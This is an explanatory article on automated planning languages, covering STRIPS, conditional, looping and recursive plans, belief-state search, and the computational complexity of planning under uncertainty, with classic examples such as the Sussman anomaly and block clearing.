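# Simple and expressive plan languages: what conditionals, loops and recursion cost a planning agent

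## What is a plan, and what can different plan languages say?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to choose actions in advance. A planning program, or planner, takes a goal and a description of the current situation and the actions an agent (a robot, a spacecraft, a piece of software) can take. It returns a plan, which is a set of instructions that achieve the goal if the agent follows them. Both the problem and the plan must be written in a formal language, and researchers have argued since the late 1960s about how much that language should allow.

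The simplest plan language allows only a list of actions. Richer languages add tests, loops and procedures that call themselves, as in ordinary programming. These features let an agent handle situations that no list covers, and they shorten some plans from a million steps to a few lines. But richer plans are generally harder to find and to check.

### States, actions and the STRIPS language

A fact is a statement that is true or false at a given moment, such as "block C is on block A". A state is the set of facts true at that moment, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A goal is a set of facts that should hold at the end. Classical planning is the task of finding a fixed sequence of actions that leads from a fully known start state to a goal. It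 assumes that every action has one certain outcome, that actions happen one at a time, and that only the agent changes the world.

The standard language for such problems is STRIPS, short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. The name first belonged to a planner, which Fikes and Nilsson described in *STRIPS* (1971), and later passed to the notation. In the stripped-down version that theorists use, a problem consists of a set of facts F, a set of actions, a start state I and a goal G, where I and G are both subsets of F. Each action *a* is three lists of facts: pre(*a*), add(*a*) and del(*a*). The agent can take *a* in state *s* if *s* contains all of pre(*a*), and the next state is

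s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Applying an action removes the facts it deletes, adds the new ones and leaves all other facts unchanged. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is applied and the final state contains every fact in the goal G.

To see how the rule works, suppose blocks A and B stand on a table and C sits on A. The goal is a single tower with A on B and B on C. The start state has five facts: C is on A, A is on the table, B is on the table, B is clear, and C is clear. A block is clear when nothing is on top of it. The table always has room. Three moves solve the problem.

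| Action | Preconditions | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move C from A to the table | C on A; C clear | C on A | C on the table; A clear |
| Move B from the table to C | B on the table; B clear; C clear | B on the table; C clear | B on C |
| Move A from the table to B | A on the table; A clear; B clear | A on the table; B clear | A on B |

After the first move, all three blocks are on the table and clear. The second move removes "B on the table" and "C clear" and adds "B on C". The third leaves the state {C on the table, B on C, A on B, A clear}, which contains both goal facts.

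Planning researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly. Completing either half of the goal first interferes with the other. A planner that finishes "A on B" first has to take A off again before it can move B. One that starts with "B on C" puts B on C while C is still on A, which leaves A under two blocks. The correct plan has to start working toward "A on B" by moving C off A, then put B on C, and only then put A on B.

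With three blocks there are only 13 possible arrangements, so a computer can try them all. With ten blocks there are almost 59 million.

### What came before STRIPS

STRIPS gave up some of the generality of an earlier approach. *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (Green, 1969) had treated planning as a branch of mathematical logic. Every fact carried an extra term for the state in which it held, and every action was a function from one state to another. To plan how to get an object to position d, Green's program QA3 tried to prove that a state exists in which the object is at d. The proof method was constructive, so a successful proof also produced an expression for that state, such as "the state that results from pushing the object from c to d, in the state that results from pushing it from b to c, in the start state". Reading this expression from the inside outward gives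 the plan, which is to push the object from b to c and then from c to d.

The logic could also express branches. In one of Green's examples, action i takes an automaton from a to either b or c, and nobody knows beforehand which. Action j leads from b to the goal, and action k leads there from c. The initial proof established that either "i then j" or "i then k" would succeed, but not which one. Green then added axioms for testing the location and choosing an action based on the result, which produced a usable plan: take i, then take j if at b, otherwise k.

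*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a technical note written while the new planner was still under construction, identified two faults in Green's approach. The first was that it merged the search through possible future states with the search for a proof that some fact holds within a single state. A general theorem prover had no good way to keep the two searches apart, and Nilsson and Fikes called the result "gross inefficiency". They considered the second fault, the frame problem, more serious. The logic needed special axioms for everything an action does *not* change. When a robot crosses a room, the boxes stay where they are, but a theorem prover cannot assume this. Somebody has to write an axiom for it, and the program may have to prove after every move that a given box has not moved.

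Add and delete lists removed the need to prove which facts an action leaves unchanged. The lists specify what changes, and the planner carries every other fact forward. The 1971 planner, whose states were collections of logical formulas and not yet plain sets of facts, still used theorem proving, but only for questions about one state at a time, such as whether a precondition follows from what the state contains. A separate procedure searched across states for actions that would reduce the difference between the current state and the goal.

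Two decades later, in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) called their answer to the frame problem "vague and flawed", since other researchers took many more years to work out precisely what the lists meant. They also described the planner as extremely limited in the problems it could solve, but suggested that such severe simplification may have made early progress possible. One simplification was to leave out branches, so STRIPS outputs only a sequence.

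### A tower of unknown height

A sequence of actions is enough for many tasks, but not for the one in *How to Clear a Block* (Manna and Waldinger, 1986). Block A is at the bottom of a tower, and the robot can lift one clear block at a time and put it on the table. The goal is for A to be clear, but whoever writes the plan does not know how many blocks are on top of it.

No fixed sequence of moves works for every tower. Each move removes at most one block from the tower, so a list of n moves fails when there are n + 1 blocks above A. A STRIPS plan also has to name particular blocks (move C, then move B), and whoever writes a plan for all towers does not know which blocks will be there.

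A short program with one test handles every case:

```
make-clear(x):
    if nothing is on x: stop
    otherwise: let y be the block on x
               make-clear(y)
               put y on the table
```

Suppose C is on B and B is on A. The call make-clear(A) finds B on A and calls make-clear(B), which finds C and calls make-clear(C). Nothing is on C, so that call ends at once. The robot puts C on the table, which completes the call for B, and then puts B on the table, which completes the call for A. For any number k of blocks above A, the same program text works, making k + 1 calls and k moves.

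The program is a generalized plan, meaning one plan that solves every problem in a family. A classical planner that can observe a particular tower of seven blocks can easily produce seven moves for it, but it cannot express a single plan for all towers as a sequence of moves. Manna and Waldinger found that discovering the recursive plan automatically required "challenging generalizations" in the proofs, even for this toy problem.

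Between the bare list and the recursive program lie several other kinds of plan, and the tower is a convenient way to compare them.

| Type of plan | What it adds | What it does for the tower |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Nothing: a list of actions | Clears A for one known tower |
| Partial order | Leaves the order open where it does not matter | Same reach; with two separate towers, the robot may alternate between them freely |
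| Conditional plan | Tests during execution, with different steps for different results | Covers every tower up to some maximum height, and grows with that height |
| Loop or finite-state controller | Repetition, steered by observations and a fixed amount of memory | Covers every height: climb to the top block, remove it, start again, until A is clear |
| Recursive program | Procedures that call themselves, with a stack of unfinished calls | Covers every height, and keeps track of the blocks still waiting |
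| Task hierarchy | Compound tasks, and methods for breaking them into smaller tasks | "Clear x" becomes "clear y, then put y on the table", or nothing at all if x is clear |

A finite-state controller is a plan in the form of a small machine whose next action depends on its internal state and the latest observation. The task hierarchy, usually a hierarchical task network (HTN), fits the ladder less neatly than the rest. Its methods look just like the recursive program, but the planner usually applies them before execution, until only executable actions remain. The robot then receives an ordinary sequence, and may need no tests or stack to carry it out. An HTN is expressive mainly because its author can specify which ways of doing the job are acceptable.

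### Richer actions are not richer plans

A language can also be extended in how it describes a single action. In the late 1980s Edwin Pednault proposed ADL, the action description language, because STRIPS handles actions poorly when their outcomes depend on the circumstances. ADL allows conditional effects, which occur only if some fact holds when the agent takes the action, and quantifiers, which cover all objects of a kind at once. For example, driving a truck to the depot has the effect that each parcel is at the depot afterward if it was in the truck beforehand. Plain STRIPS would need a separate driving action for each possible load.

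PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, standardized such features. Drew McDermott and colleagues developed it in 1998, mainly so that planners could compete on the same problems in the first International Planning Competition. Its first version included conditional effects, and the 2002 version added numerical quantities, such as fuel, and actions with durations. PDDL describes planning problems but does not fix the form of the plan, which in practice is usually a sequence or a partial order.

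With a conditional effect, the outcome of an action depends on the state of the world, whereas a conditional plan has the agent choose its next action based on what it observes. The two are easy to confuse because both contain an "if". "Drive to the depot; any parcels aboard arrive too" is one action in a fixed sequence, and the driver never has to look in the back. "Look in the back; if the parcel is missing, return for it" is a plan with a branch, and it requires an observation. Removing conditional effects from a problem makes the problem larger or the plan longer, but it does not give the agent any new decisions to make.

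Whoever defines the actions still has some choice about where an action ends and a plan begins. If the robot has an action "sweep" that puts every block above x on the table, a one-step sequence clears any tower. The repetition then happens inside the action, in the software that drives the arm. In 1970, Nilsson and Fikes already counted special-purpose programs among the actions that a planner could chain together by search. A simple plan language can therefore be enough for many tasks, provided that somebody has written sufficiently powerful actions and that their descriptions are accurate.

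### Finding, checking and executing

A richer plan language affects finding, checking and executing a plan in different ways. Finding a plan means searching for one that reaches the goal. Checking it, also called plan verification, means showing before execution that it meets its requirement in every case it covers. Executing it means carrying it out in the real world, where the description of the world used for planning may be wrong.

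Checking a STRIPS sequence is easy because a checker can apply the transition rule once per step and inspect the final state. The block-clearing program needs a proof, because testing it on towers of one, two and fifty blocks doesn't prove that it works on a tower of fifty-one. The proof is by induction. The program works when nothing is on x, and if it works with k blocks above x, it works with k + 1, because the inner call clears y and the robot can then remove y. The proof also assumes that the inner call leaves y in place and puts nothing new on x. This is true here because the program only puts blocks on the table, but a checker has to verify it.

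Plan languages also differ in what an agent needs to execute them. A conditional plan needs sensors for its tests, and a recursive plan needs memory for its unfinished calls. An agent can in principle run a sequence without sensing, but in practice it has to monitor sequences too. STRIPS made plans for Shakey, a mobile robot, and Fikes and Nilsson recalled that the state after an action often differed from the one the planner had expected. They therefore built an execution monitor that handled surprises outside the plan, which remained a plain sequence. For each point in the plan, the monitor identified only the facts on which the remaining steps depended. After every action it checked the goal first, then went backward through these sets of facts until it found one that held. The robot resumed from there, so it could skip steps that had by chance become unnecessary and repeat steps that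 had failed. If no set held, the system made a new plan.

Language model agents have a similar division of labor. A language model is a program trained to continue text, and a language model agent is such a model working on a task by calling tools and reading their results. The model writes a tool call, a short structured request to run a command, search the web or edit a file. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs the request, adds the result to the text the model reads next, and determines when to stop. A model that makes one call at a time may never write down a plan. If it instead writes a script that loops over two hundred files and tests each one, it has produced a plan with control flow (the part of a program that determines which step comes next), and the harness will run that plan whether or not anyone has checked it.

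### How hard the simplest case already is

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the time or memory needed to solve it grows with the size of the input. They usually study yes-or-no questions, such as "does this planning problem have a solution?", and sort them into classes:

- P: a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.
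- NP: whenever the answer is yes, there is a piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, though finding it may take far longer.
- PSPACE: a polynomial amount of memory is enough, however long the computation runs.
- EXPTIME: the time may grow exponentially, roughly doubling (or worse) with each addition to the input.
- EXPSPACE: even the memory may grow exponentially.
- Undecidable: no program gives the right answer for every input, whatever its time and memory.

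Each class from P to EXPSPACE contains the ones listed before it. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it, so an efficient method for that problem would give an efficient method for every other problem in the class.

The baseline for planning comes from Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*: deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete. Part of the reason is that plans can be enormous. With n facts there are up to 2ⁿ states, and a shortest plan may pass through a large share of them. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks takes fewer than 300 facts to describe and 1,048,575 moves to solve. (A recursive program for it fits in a few lines.)

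A computer can determine whether a plan exists without storing the plan. To check whether state S₂ is reachable from S₁ within N steps, it tries every possible halfway state S₃ and checks each half in the same way, allowing N/2 steps and reusing the first half's memory for the second. This recursion is only about log₂ N levels deep. When N = 2ⁿ, there are about n levels, each storing a few states, so the memory stays small although the running time becomes enormous. The problem is therefore in PSPACE. To show that nothing in PSPACE is harder, Bylander turned each possible step of a memory-limited computer into a STRIPS action, whose preconditions describe the computer's current condition and whose effects describe the next one. A planner that could solve all STRIPS problems quickly could then predict the outcome of any such computation quickly.

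The problem remains PSPACE-complete even when every action has at most two preconditions, both positive (they require facts to be true), and two effects. If actions have only positive preconditions and can only add facts, the problem is in P, because no action can prevent another. A planner can keep taking every available action until no new facts appear, then check whether the goal is met. Bylander also allowed negative preconditions, which require a fact to be false. Planning without deletions then becomes NP-complete, which most computer scientists still regard as intractable, because adding a fact can block an action that the agent needs later. Planning with deletions is in P when actions have no preconditions, or when they have only positive preconditions and a single effect each. A slightly modified blocks world fits the second case, since a planner can always put every block on the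 table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. This method can take more moves than necessary, and finding the *shortest* blocks-world plan is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP.

According to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026), planning is known to be NP-hard when every action has exactly one precondition and one effect, but more than thirty years after Bylander's paper it was still not known whether this case belongs to NP.

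These are worst-case results, so they do not rule out a planner that solves most of the problems people care about. Bylander did not address the merits of such heuristic methods. The results apply to every style of planner, including hierarchical and reactive ones, even in the easiest setting, where the start state is fully known, actions have certain outcomes, and the planner only has to decide whether a plan exists.

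## Why is it harder to find a plan that branches?

A classical planner can predict the result of every action, so its plans never need a test. It cannot do this if the agent does not know its starting state or if an action has several possible outcomes. Different circumstances may then require different next steps, and the planner has to prepare for every case in advance.

In *Knowledge and the Action Description Language A*, Lobo, Mendez and Taylor give the example of a robot that has to change the bulb of a halogen lamp. If the switch is on when the robot screws in the new bulb, the heat burns out the robot's circuits. The robot can flip the switch to its other position, but it does not know whether the switch starts on or off.

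No fixed sequence of these two actions is safe. Suppose the robot turns the switch k times before it changes the bulb. If k is even, the switch ends up where it began, and the robot burns out if the lamp was on. If k is odd, the robot burns out if the lamp was off. A further action, checking the switch, makes a safe plan possible:

```
check the switch
if it is on: turn the switch
change the bulb
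```

### Searching through choices and outcomes

A planner can find this plan by AND-OR search, which explores a graph with two types of node. At an OR node, the planner chooses an action and needs only one that works. At an AND node, the action has several possible results, and the planner needs a way to continue from each one.

| What the robot knows | Action | Possible results | Does it work? |
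|---|---|---|---|
| Switch is on or off | Change the bulb | Bulb replaced, or robot burned out | No: one result is a dead end |
| Switch is on or off | Turn the switch | Switch is off or on | No progress: the robot knows as little as before |
| Switch is on or off | Check the switch | Known to be on, or known to be off | Yes, if both cases below work |
| Switch is off | Change the bulb | Bulb replaced | Yes |
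| Switch is on | Turn the switch | Switch is off | Yes, because the previous case works |

In classical planning a solution is one path through the graph, but a branching plan is a subgraph with one action at each OR node and every result at each AND node. If each action has two results and no two branches meet, a plan that runs for ten steps has 1,024 endings, and one that runs for twenty has more than a million. The planner must reject an action if even one case below it can't reach the goal, so it may solve most of those cases and then have to discard the work.

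Branches can also rejoin, which keeps many plans short. In the lamp plan, both branches lead to "change the bulb" with the switch off. A robot can therefore repair n lamps one by one with n tests, even though the switches have 2ⁿ possible combinations of positions. Rejoining doesn't help when the right action depends on all the facts together. Suppose a control room has n gauges, each reading high or low, and every combination of readings requires a different key. Any plan that covers all the cases needs 2ⁿ different endings, which is 1,024 for ten gauges and over a billion for thirty.

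### Searching through states of knowledge

The left-hand column of the table lists only what the robot knows about the lamp's state. A belief state is the set of world states that an agent considers possible at a given moment. The robot starts with the belief state {on, off}, and checking the switch leaves it with either {on} or {off}.

When the agent takes an action *a* in a belief state B, the planner collects every state that could result:

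B′ = all states that *a* can produce from some state in B

If the agent then observes *o*, only the states that fit the observation remain:

B″ = all states in B′ in which the agent would observe *o*

Observation therefore removes possibilities, while an action with an uncertain outcome, such as tossing a coin, can add them. An observation may also leave some facts unknown. In another example from Lobo and colleagues, an agent wakes up in a room without knowing whether it is facing the door or whether the door is open, so four states are possible. If the agent looks, the planner has to prepare for three possible belief states: facing an open door, facing a closed door, and facing away without knowing whether the door is open.

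Sometimes a plan can do without observation altogether. *Disarming a Bomb*, a worked example for the planner Cassandra, concerns two packages, one of which contains a bomb that the agent can disarm by dunking the package. Cassandra's plan X-rays both packages and then decides which one to dunk. But the agent can always dunk both, so a plan with no test would also succeed. Researchers call the search for such a plan, one fixed sequence that works from every possible start state and for every outcome, conformant planning. (Some planners translate these problems into classical ones.)

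The difficulty is the number of belief states. With n facts there are 2ⁿ possible states, and each can be in or out of a belief state, which gives 2 to the power 2ⁿ combinations. Three facts give 8 states and 256 combinations. Five facts give 32 states and more than four billion combinations.

### A test the agent can carry out

A conditional plan must cover every case and also let the agent determine which case it is in. Manna and Waldinger, in the same work as their block-clearing program, illustrated the problem with a puzzle in which a monkey faces two boxes, one holding a banana and the other a bomb, and cannot tell them apart. In the older logic of states and actions, a theorem prover can easily prove that the monkey can get the banana, and the proof yields a plan: if going to box a would get the monkey the banana, go to box a, and otherwise go to box b. The plan succeeds in both cases,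 but the monkey can't follow it because the test depends on the result of an action it has not taken. Manna and Waldinger's alternative logic treats plans as objects, whose tests can refer only to the state in which the agent makes them.

This restriction excludes tests about hypothetical futures, but an agent may also not know facts about the present. Son and Baral (2001) describe an agent that wants to get through a door that may be locked. If the agent does not know whether the door is locked, it cannot follow the plan "if the door is unlocked, push it; otherwise flip the lock and push", so a correct plan begins by checking the lock.

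Levesque (1996), in *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?*, pointed out that programs for generating conditional plans already existed, but nobody had clearly specified what those programs were looking for. Levesque treated a plan as a program in a small robot language with tests and loops. The planner must find a program that the robot *knows*, before it starts, will lead to a goal state. The robot can start without knowing a fact, as long as it knows it will have found out by the time it needs the fact.

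In Levesque's airport example, which the slides *On the Semantics of Deliberation in IndiGolog* reproduce, a traveler has to catch a flight but doesn't know its gate. The plan is to go to the airport, check the departures board, and go to gate A if the flight is there or to gate B otherwise. At home, the traveler cannot know which branch will apply, but does know that the board will show the gate. Without checking the board, the traveler would have no way to choose between the branches, even though each leads to the right gate in its own case.

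Levesque's account assumes exact sensors and actions with certain outcomes. Robots rarely have either, so Belle (2018), in *On Plans With Loops and Noise*, redefined a correct plan in terms of degrees of belief. A robot with a noisy distance sensor may never know for certain that it has reached the wall, however often it measures, so its specification has to include how confident it should be when it stops.

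### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

When outcomes are uncertain, "the plan works" can mean more than one thing. *Weak, strong, and strong cyclic planning via symbolic model checking* (Pistore and Roveri, 2003) distinguishes three kinds of solution. Suppose the goal is for a die to show six.

- A weak plan has a chance of reaching the goal. Throwing the die once is a weak plan.
- A strong plan reaches the goal whatever happens, within a limited number of steps. Picking up the die and setting it down with the six on top is a strong plan, if the rules allow it.
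- A strong cyclic plan may repeat itself, but it never enters a state from which it can no longer reach the goal. Throwing the die until it shows six is a strong cyclic plan.

No number of throws guarantees a six, so the strong cyclic plan has no fixed maximum length. But the chance of failure falls to about 2.6 percent after twenty throws and about 0.01 percent after fifty, and the probability of succeeding eventually is 1. This holds only if each throw has a real chance of success, however the earlier ones went. A robot's plan to keep pulling at a stuck drawer counts as strong cyclic if somebody has described pulling as an action that sometimes opens the drawer. If the drawer is in fact locked, the robot will pull forever.

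When the agent can observe the whole state, simple procedures find these plans. For a strong plan, the planner starts with the set of goal states and works backward, adding any state in which some action has *all* its outcomes inside the set, until it can add no more. A strong plan exists if the final set contains the start state. For a strong cyclic plan, the planner can start with all states and actions. It removes every state from which the remaining actions offer no path to the goal, then every action that might lead to a removed state, and repeats until nothing changes. If the start state remains, a strong cyclic plan exists. *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (Traverso, 1999) gave an algorithm that always either returns such a plan or correctly reports that there is none.

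Both procedures run in time polynomial in the number of states, which is itself exponential in the number of facts.

### How much harder uncertainty makes planning

The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a plan exists that is certain to succeed, or that succeeds with probability 1 when loops are allowed. It adds one class to those introduced with Bylander's results, 2-EXPTIME, which contains problems solvable in doubly exponential time, meaning 2 to a power that is itself exponential in the size of the input.

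| Setting | Difficulty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Classical planning: known start, certain outcomes | PSPACE-complete | The plan may be very long, but the planner only needs to remember a few states at a time |
| Full observation, uncertain outcomes | EXPTIME-complete | The plan needs a reply to every outcome, as a winning chess strategy needs a reply to every move |
| No observation | EXPSPACE-complete | The plan is a sequence again, but the planner has to track a set of up to 2ⁿ possible states |
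| Partial observation, uncertain outcomes | 2-EXPTIME-complete | The plan needs a reply to every outcome, and the planner has to track sets of states |

Littman proved the result for full observation in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* (1997), and Haslum and Jonsson proved the one for no observation in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* (1999). Rintanen added the last row in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (2004) and gave new proofs of hardness for the two cases above it. These proofs make the source of the difficulty easier to see.

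Rintanen builds on Bylander's imitation of a memory-limited computer, in which facts record what each memory cell contains. To add branching, Rintanen imitates a computation that resembles a game. When only one continuation has to succeed, the plan chooses it, and when all of them have to, an action with an uncertain outcome selects one. Such computations, when limited to polynomial memory, can solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME, which is a classic theorem in computer science.

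To show how much harder planning becomes when observations are missing, Rintanen constructs a planning problem that imitates a computer with exponentially many memory cells. There are far too many cells to give each one its own facts, so the problem tracks only one, chosen by the unknown start state. Identifying one cell among 2ⁿ takes only about n yes-or-no facts. The agent can't observe which cell is tracked, and the plan must work whichever one it is, so the plan has to handle every cell correctly.

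By these measures, not knowing the state makes planning harder than branching does. Finding a conformant plan, which has no branches, is EXPSPACE-complete, while finding a branching plan with full observation is EXPTIME-complete. Sensors that reveal the whole state can thus make the planner's task easier as well as the agent's. Sensors that reveal only part of the state let the agent solve more problems than it could without them, but make deciding whether a solution exists even harder than in the conformant case.

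These results depend on what the actions can do. Haslum and Jonsson allowed uncertain outcomes and conditional effects. Rintanen showed that planning without observation is still EXPSPACE-complete when every outcome is certain, if actions can have conditional effects. Haslum and Jonsson found that with neither uncertain outcomes nor conditional effects, the problem is only PSPACE-complete, like classical planning, however little the agent knows at the start. Each action then makes the same changes in every state the agent considers possible, so the agent's uncertainty can't grow. With conditional effects, an action can do different things in different possible states, as changing the bulb does in the lamp problem, so the planner has to track those states separately.

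Planning for an agent with sensors is also easier when actions have deterministic outcomes. With full observation, the only uncertainty is about the start state, and the planner can check the possible start states one at a time, which keeps the problem in PSPACE. With partial observation, the problem becomes EXPSPACE-complete. Observations can divide the possible states among the branches, but an action never leads from one state to several possible states, so the belief states on all branches together never contain more states than the initial belief state.

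Short plans are easier to find. Littman showed that planning with full observation is PSPACE-complete if the plan is limited to a polynomial number of steps. Haslum and Jonsson showed that conformant planning with a similar limit is also in PSPACE, because a computer can write down a candidate sequence and check each possible execution in turn.

Accepting some risk can make planning harder. Rintanen cites a proof by Madani, Hanks and Condon that, without observation, no algorithm can decide in every case whether there is a plan that succeeds with a probability of at least 90 percent. An algorithm can decide whether there is a plan that always succeeds, because the planner has to track only which states are possible, and there are finitely many sets of states. For 90 percent, it has to track their exact probabilities, which can take infinitely many values. However long a plan is, a longer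 one might be slightly more likely to succeed, so the planner has no general way to tell when to stop looking.

### Should one plan cover every situation?

A branching plan covers the outcomes its author listed. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed the universal plan, which specifies a reaction to every possible situation, so that robots could cope with anything that might happen, including sabotage. A universal plan therefore contains every classical plan for the goal, and the environment's behavior during execution determines which part the robot uses.

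Assuming that the robot can always see the switch, a universal plan for the lamp might be: if the new bulb is in, do nothing; if the switch is on, turn it; otherwise change the bulb. If somebody turns the lamp back on while the robot is reaching for the bulb, the robot follows the same rules and turns the switch again, without having to keep track of its place in a sequence. Today most researchers would call this plan a policy, a rule that specifies which action to take in each state.

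In *Universal Planning: An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea* (1989), Matthew Ginsberg used a counting argument to object that universal plans would generally be too large. A robot with n yes-or-no sensors can receive 2ⁿ different readings. If it has two actions to choose from, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ policies, or ways to assign an action to every reading. Ten sensors already give 2¹⁰²⁴ policies. Only 2ᴸ descriptions are L bits long, so giving each policy its own description takes about 2ⁿ bits per policy. In any notation, fewer than one policy in 500 can have a description ten or more bits shorter than 2ⁿ bits. With fifty sensors, a typical policy would fill about 140 terabytes.

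David Chapman replied the same year in *Penguins Can Make Cake*. Ginsberg had argued that universal plans could not handle tasks such as stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Chapman built a program, Blockhead, that solved this task without a huge table of situations. Blockhead used a simulated visual system to pick out the few blocks that mattered at each moment, so its rules did not have to cover every arrangement of the others.

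Ginsberg's arithmetic is correct, but it applies to typical policies, which assign actions to readings arbitrarily and which nobody would want. Useful behavior tends to have patterns that a short description can exploit. The block-clearing program covers infinitely many towers in four lines, and the lamp's universal plan stays at three rules no matter how many irrelevant sensors the robot has. Blockhead shows that one apparently hopeless task had such a pattern, but some tasks have none, such as the control room with a different key for each combination of gauges. Chapman's solution also required a person to work out what the robot should look at, which is part of what a planner was supposed to do.

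Later planners often avoid the issue by covering fewer states. A strong cyclic policy needs an action only for the states that the agent could reach by following it, which may be a tiny fraction of all states. Many planners for fully observable problems find such a policy using a classical planner. They first assume that the agent can choose each action's outcome, which turns the problem into a classical one. Any sequence that solves it is a weak plan for the original problem. They then look for an outcome that the sequence ignores, plan again from the resulting state, and continue until every reachable state has an action. If an outcome leads to a dead end, they rule out the action that caused it and search for another route. The method works well when most of the ignored outcomes lead back to states that the policy already covers, as a failed grasp usually does.

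With partial observation, planners have to handle huge belief states. In *Strong Planning under Partial Observability*, Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues (2006) represented them with binary decision diagrams, which store logical formulas compactly. A formula such as "the switch is off" can stand for an enormous set of states, and the planner can compute an action's effect on the whole set without listing its members. Their planner, MBP, often outperformed its competitors by orders of magnitude. The best search strategy they compared combined estimates of the distance to the goal with a preference for actions that reduce the agent's uncertainty. Neither technique avoids the worst case, since some sets of states have no compact diagram. A planner can also leave out most branches and replan when something unexpected happens, provided the agent can still recover at that point.

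## Why is it harder to find a plan that loops or calls itself?

A conditional plan can cover only finitely many cases. Strong cyclic plans contain loops, but each solves a single problem with a finite set of states, which the planner can in principle search exhaustively. The block-clearing program has to work for towers of every height, and no search can go through them all. The planner must therefore prove that its plan works on towers it has never examined, or accept weaker evidence that it does.

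### A program from a proof

Like Green, Manna and Waldinger extract the plan from a finished proof, but a recursive plan comes from a proof by induction.

The claim to prove is that for every state and every block x, some plan makes x clear. The proof may assume that the claim already holds for every block above x in the same state. It then has two cases:

- Nothing is on x, so the empty plan works.
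- Some block y is on x. Since y is above x, the assumption provides a plan that clears y. The agent follows that plan and then puts y on the table.

The program has the same structure. The split into two cases becomes the test, and the use of the assumption becomes the recursive call make-clear(y).

The restriction to blocks *above* x keeps the program from running forever. Without it, the proof could apply the assumption to x itself, and the resulting program for make-clear(x) would just call make-clear(x) again. An induction therefore needs a well-founded ordering, one in which no chain of ever smaller elements goes on forever. "Above" provides such an ordering because towers are finite, so each chain of calls ends at a block with nothing on it.

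But the proof has a gap. The assumption guarantees only that y will be clear after the inner plan, not that y will still be on x. If C is on y, an inner plan could put C on the table, put y on the table and then put C on x. Block y is then clear, as the assumption requires, but putting it on the table leaves C on x.

Manna and Waldinger built the frame axioms, which state what an action leaves unchanged, into one of the prover's basic rules. But these axioms describe single actions, and the inner plan and its length are unknown. The prover still has to replace the original claim with a stronger one: for every state and every block x, some plan makes x clear *and does not change what is directly on top of any block below x*.

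The assumption about y is now stronger too. Block x is below y, so y is still on x after the inner plan, and moving y to the table clears x. Neither the inner plan nor this last move changes what is on the blocks below x, so the stronger claim holds for x as well, with no change to the program.

### Why a machine has trouble strengthening the claim

A stronger claim can be easier to prove by induction because the induction hypothesis is stronger too. Mathematicians routinely strengthen claims this way, but it is hard for a machine to find the missing condition here because the original claim doesn't mention the blocks below x. The new claim also must not be too strong. For example, "Some plan clears x without moving any other block" is false whenever something is on x.

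In ordinary first-order logic without induction, a prover doesn't have to come up with new formulas. Any provable statement has a proof built from pieces of the statement and the axioms, so the prover can limit its search to those pieces. This guarantee fails once induction is allowed. The proof may then need a formula that appears nowhere in the problem, and there are infinitely many candidates.

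Ireland and Bundy (1996), in *Productive use of failure in inductive proof*, counted generalization among the "eureka steps" that most inductive provers left to the user. They tried to automate such steps by learning from failed attempts. Their system used rippling, a method that rewrites the conclusion of an induction to make it match the assumption. The way the rewriting failed helped identify what was missing. A similar analysis could help with the tower, where the obvious proof gets stuck at "y is still on x", one instance of the condition the prover has to add.

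### Small cases first

*Planning with Loops* (Levesque, 2005) proposes generating looping plans without proving them correct. Its planner, KPLANNER, looks for a plan that works in small cases and then tries it on larger ones.

Take a robot that has to chop down a tree and put away the axe, without knowing how many blows the tree will need. For a tree that needs at most two, a conditional plan is enough: look, chop if the tree is standing, look again, chop again if necessary, and put the axe away. The steps repeat in a regular pattern, so the plan could be an unrolled version of a loop:

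```
look
while the tree is standing:
    chop
    look
put the axe away
```

KPLANNER searches for such a loop using a low limit on the number of blows, then tests the loop it finds up to a higher limit. If the loop fails the test, the planner looks for another. This saves work because small cases are quick to search, and running a finished plan on a large case takes far less computation than finding a plan for it.

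A plan that loops or calls itself can pass every test it is given and still fail on a larger problem. For example, if the table in the blocks world had room for only fifty blocks, the block-clearing program would pass every test with up to fifty blocks above A and fail with fifty-one.

For some problems, however, testing a plan on finitely many cases is enough to prove it correct. Hu and Levesque, in *A Correctness Result for Reasoning About One-Dimensional Planning Problems* (2011), showed this for one-dimensional problems. In these, roughly, only one quantity has no upper limit, such as the number of blows needed to fell the tree, and the agent can only count it down and notice when it reaches zero. Everything else, including the agent's place in the plan, can take only finitely many values. In a long enough run, some combination of these values must therefore repeat, and a larger problem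 only adds more rounds of the same cycle. If the plan succeeds for every starting number up to a certain bound, it succeeds for all of them. They built a planner on this result that efficiently produced provably correct plans for one-dimensional problems.

### Loops whose effects add up

Siddharth Srivastava, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein looked for loops so regular that a program can calculate when they will succeed. Their method counts the objects of each kind and records how one pass through the loop changes each count.

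*Tractability of Planning with Loops* (Srivastava et al., 2015) points out that a household robot doing laundry may not know in advance how often it must repeat an action. Suppose each pass through a loop takes one shirt from a basket and hangs it up with two clothespins, and the robot starts with s shirts and p pins. After k passes, s − k shirts and p − 2k pins are left. The loop ends when k = s, so it succeeds exactly when p ≥ 2s. The planner can work this out without running the loop, and the answer holds for any number of shirts.

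The calculation can still work when the loop contains a branch. If the basket also contains b sheets, which take three pins each, the robot needs 2s + 3b pins, whatever order the laundry comes out in. The method fails when loops can raise and lower several counts and choose their next step by testing which counts are zero. Such loops can simulate any computer program, so no method can determine in every case whether they will succeed.

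### Searching for small controllers and programs

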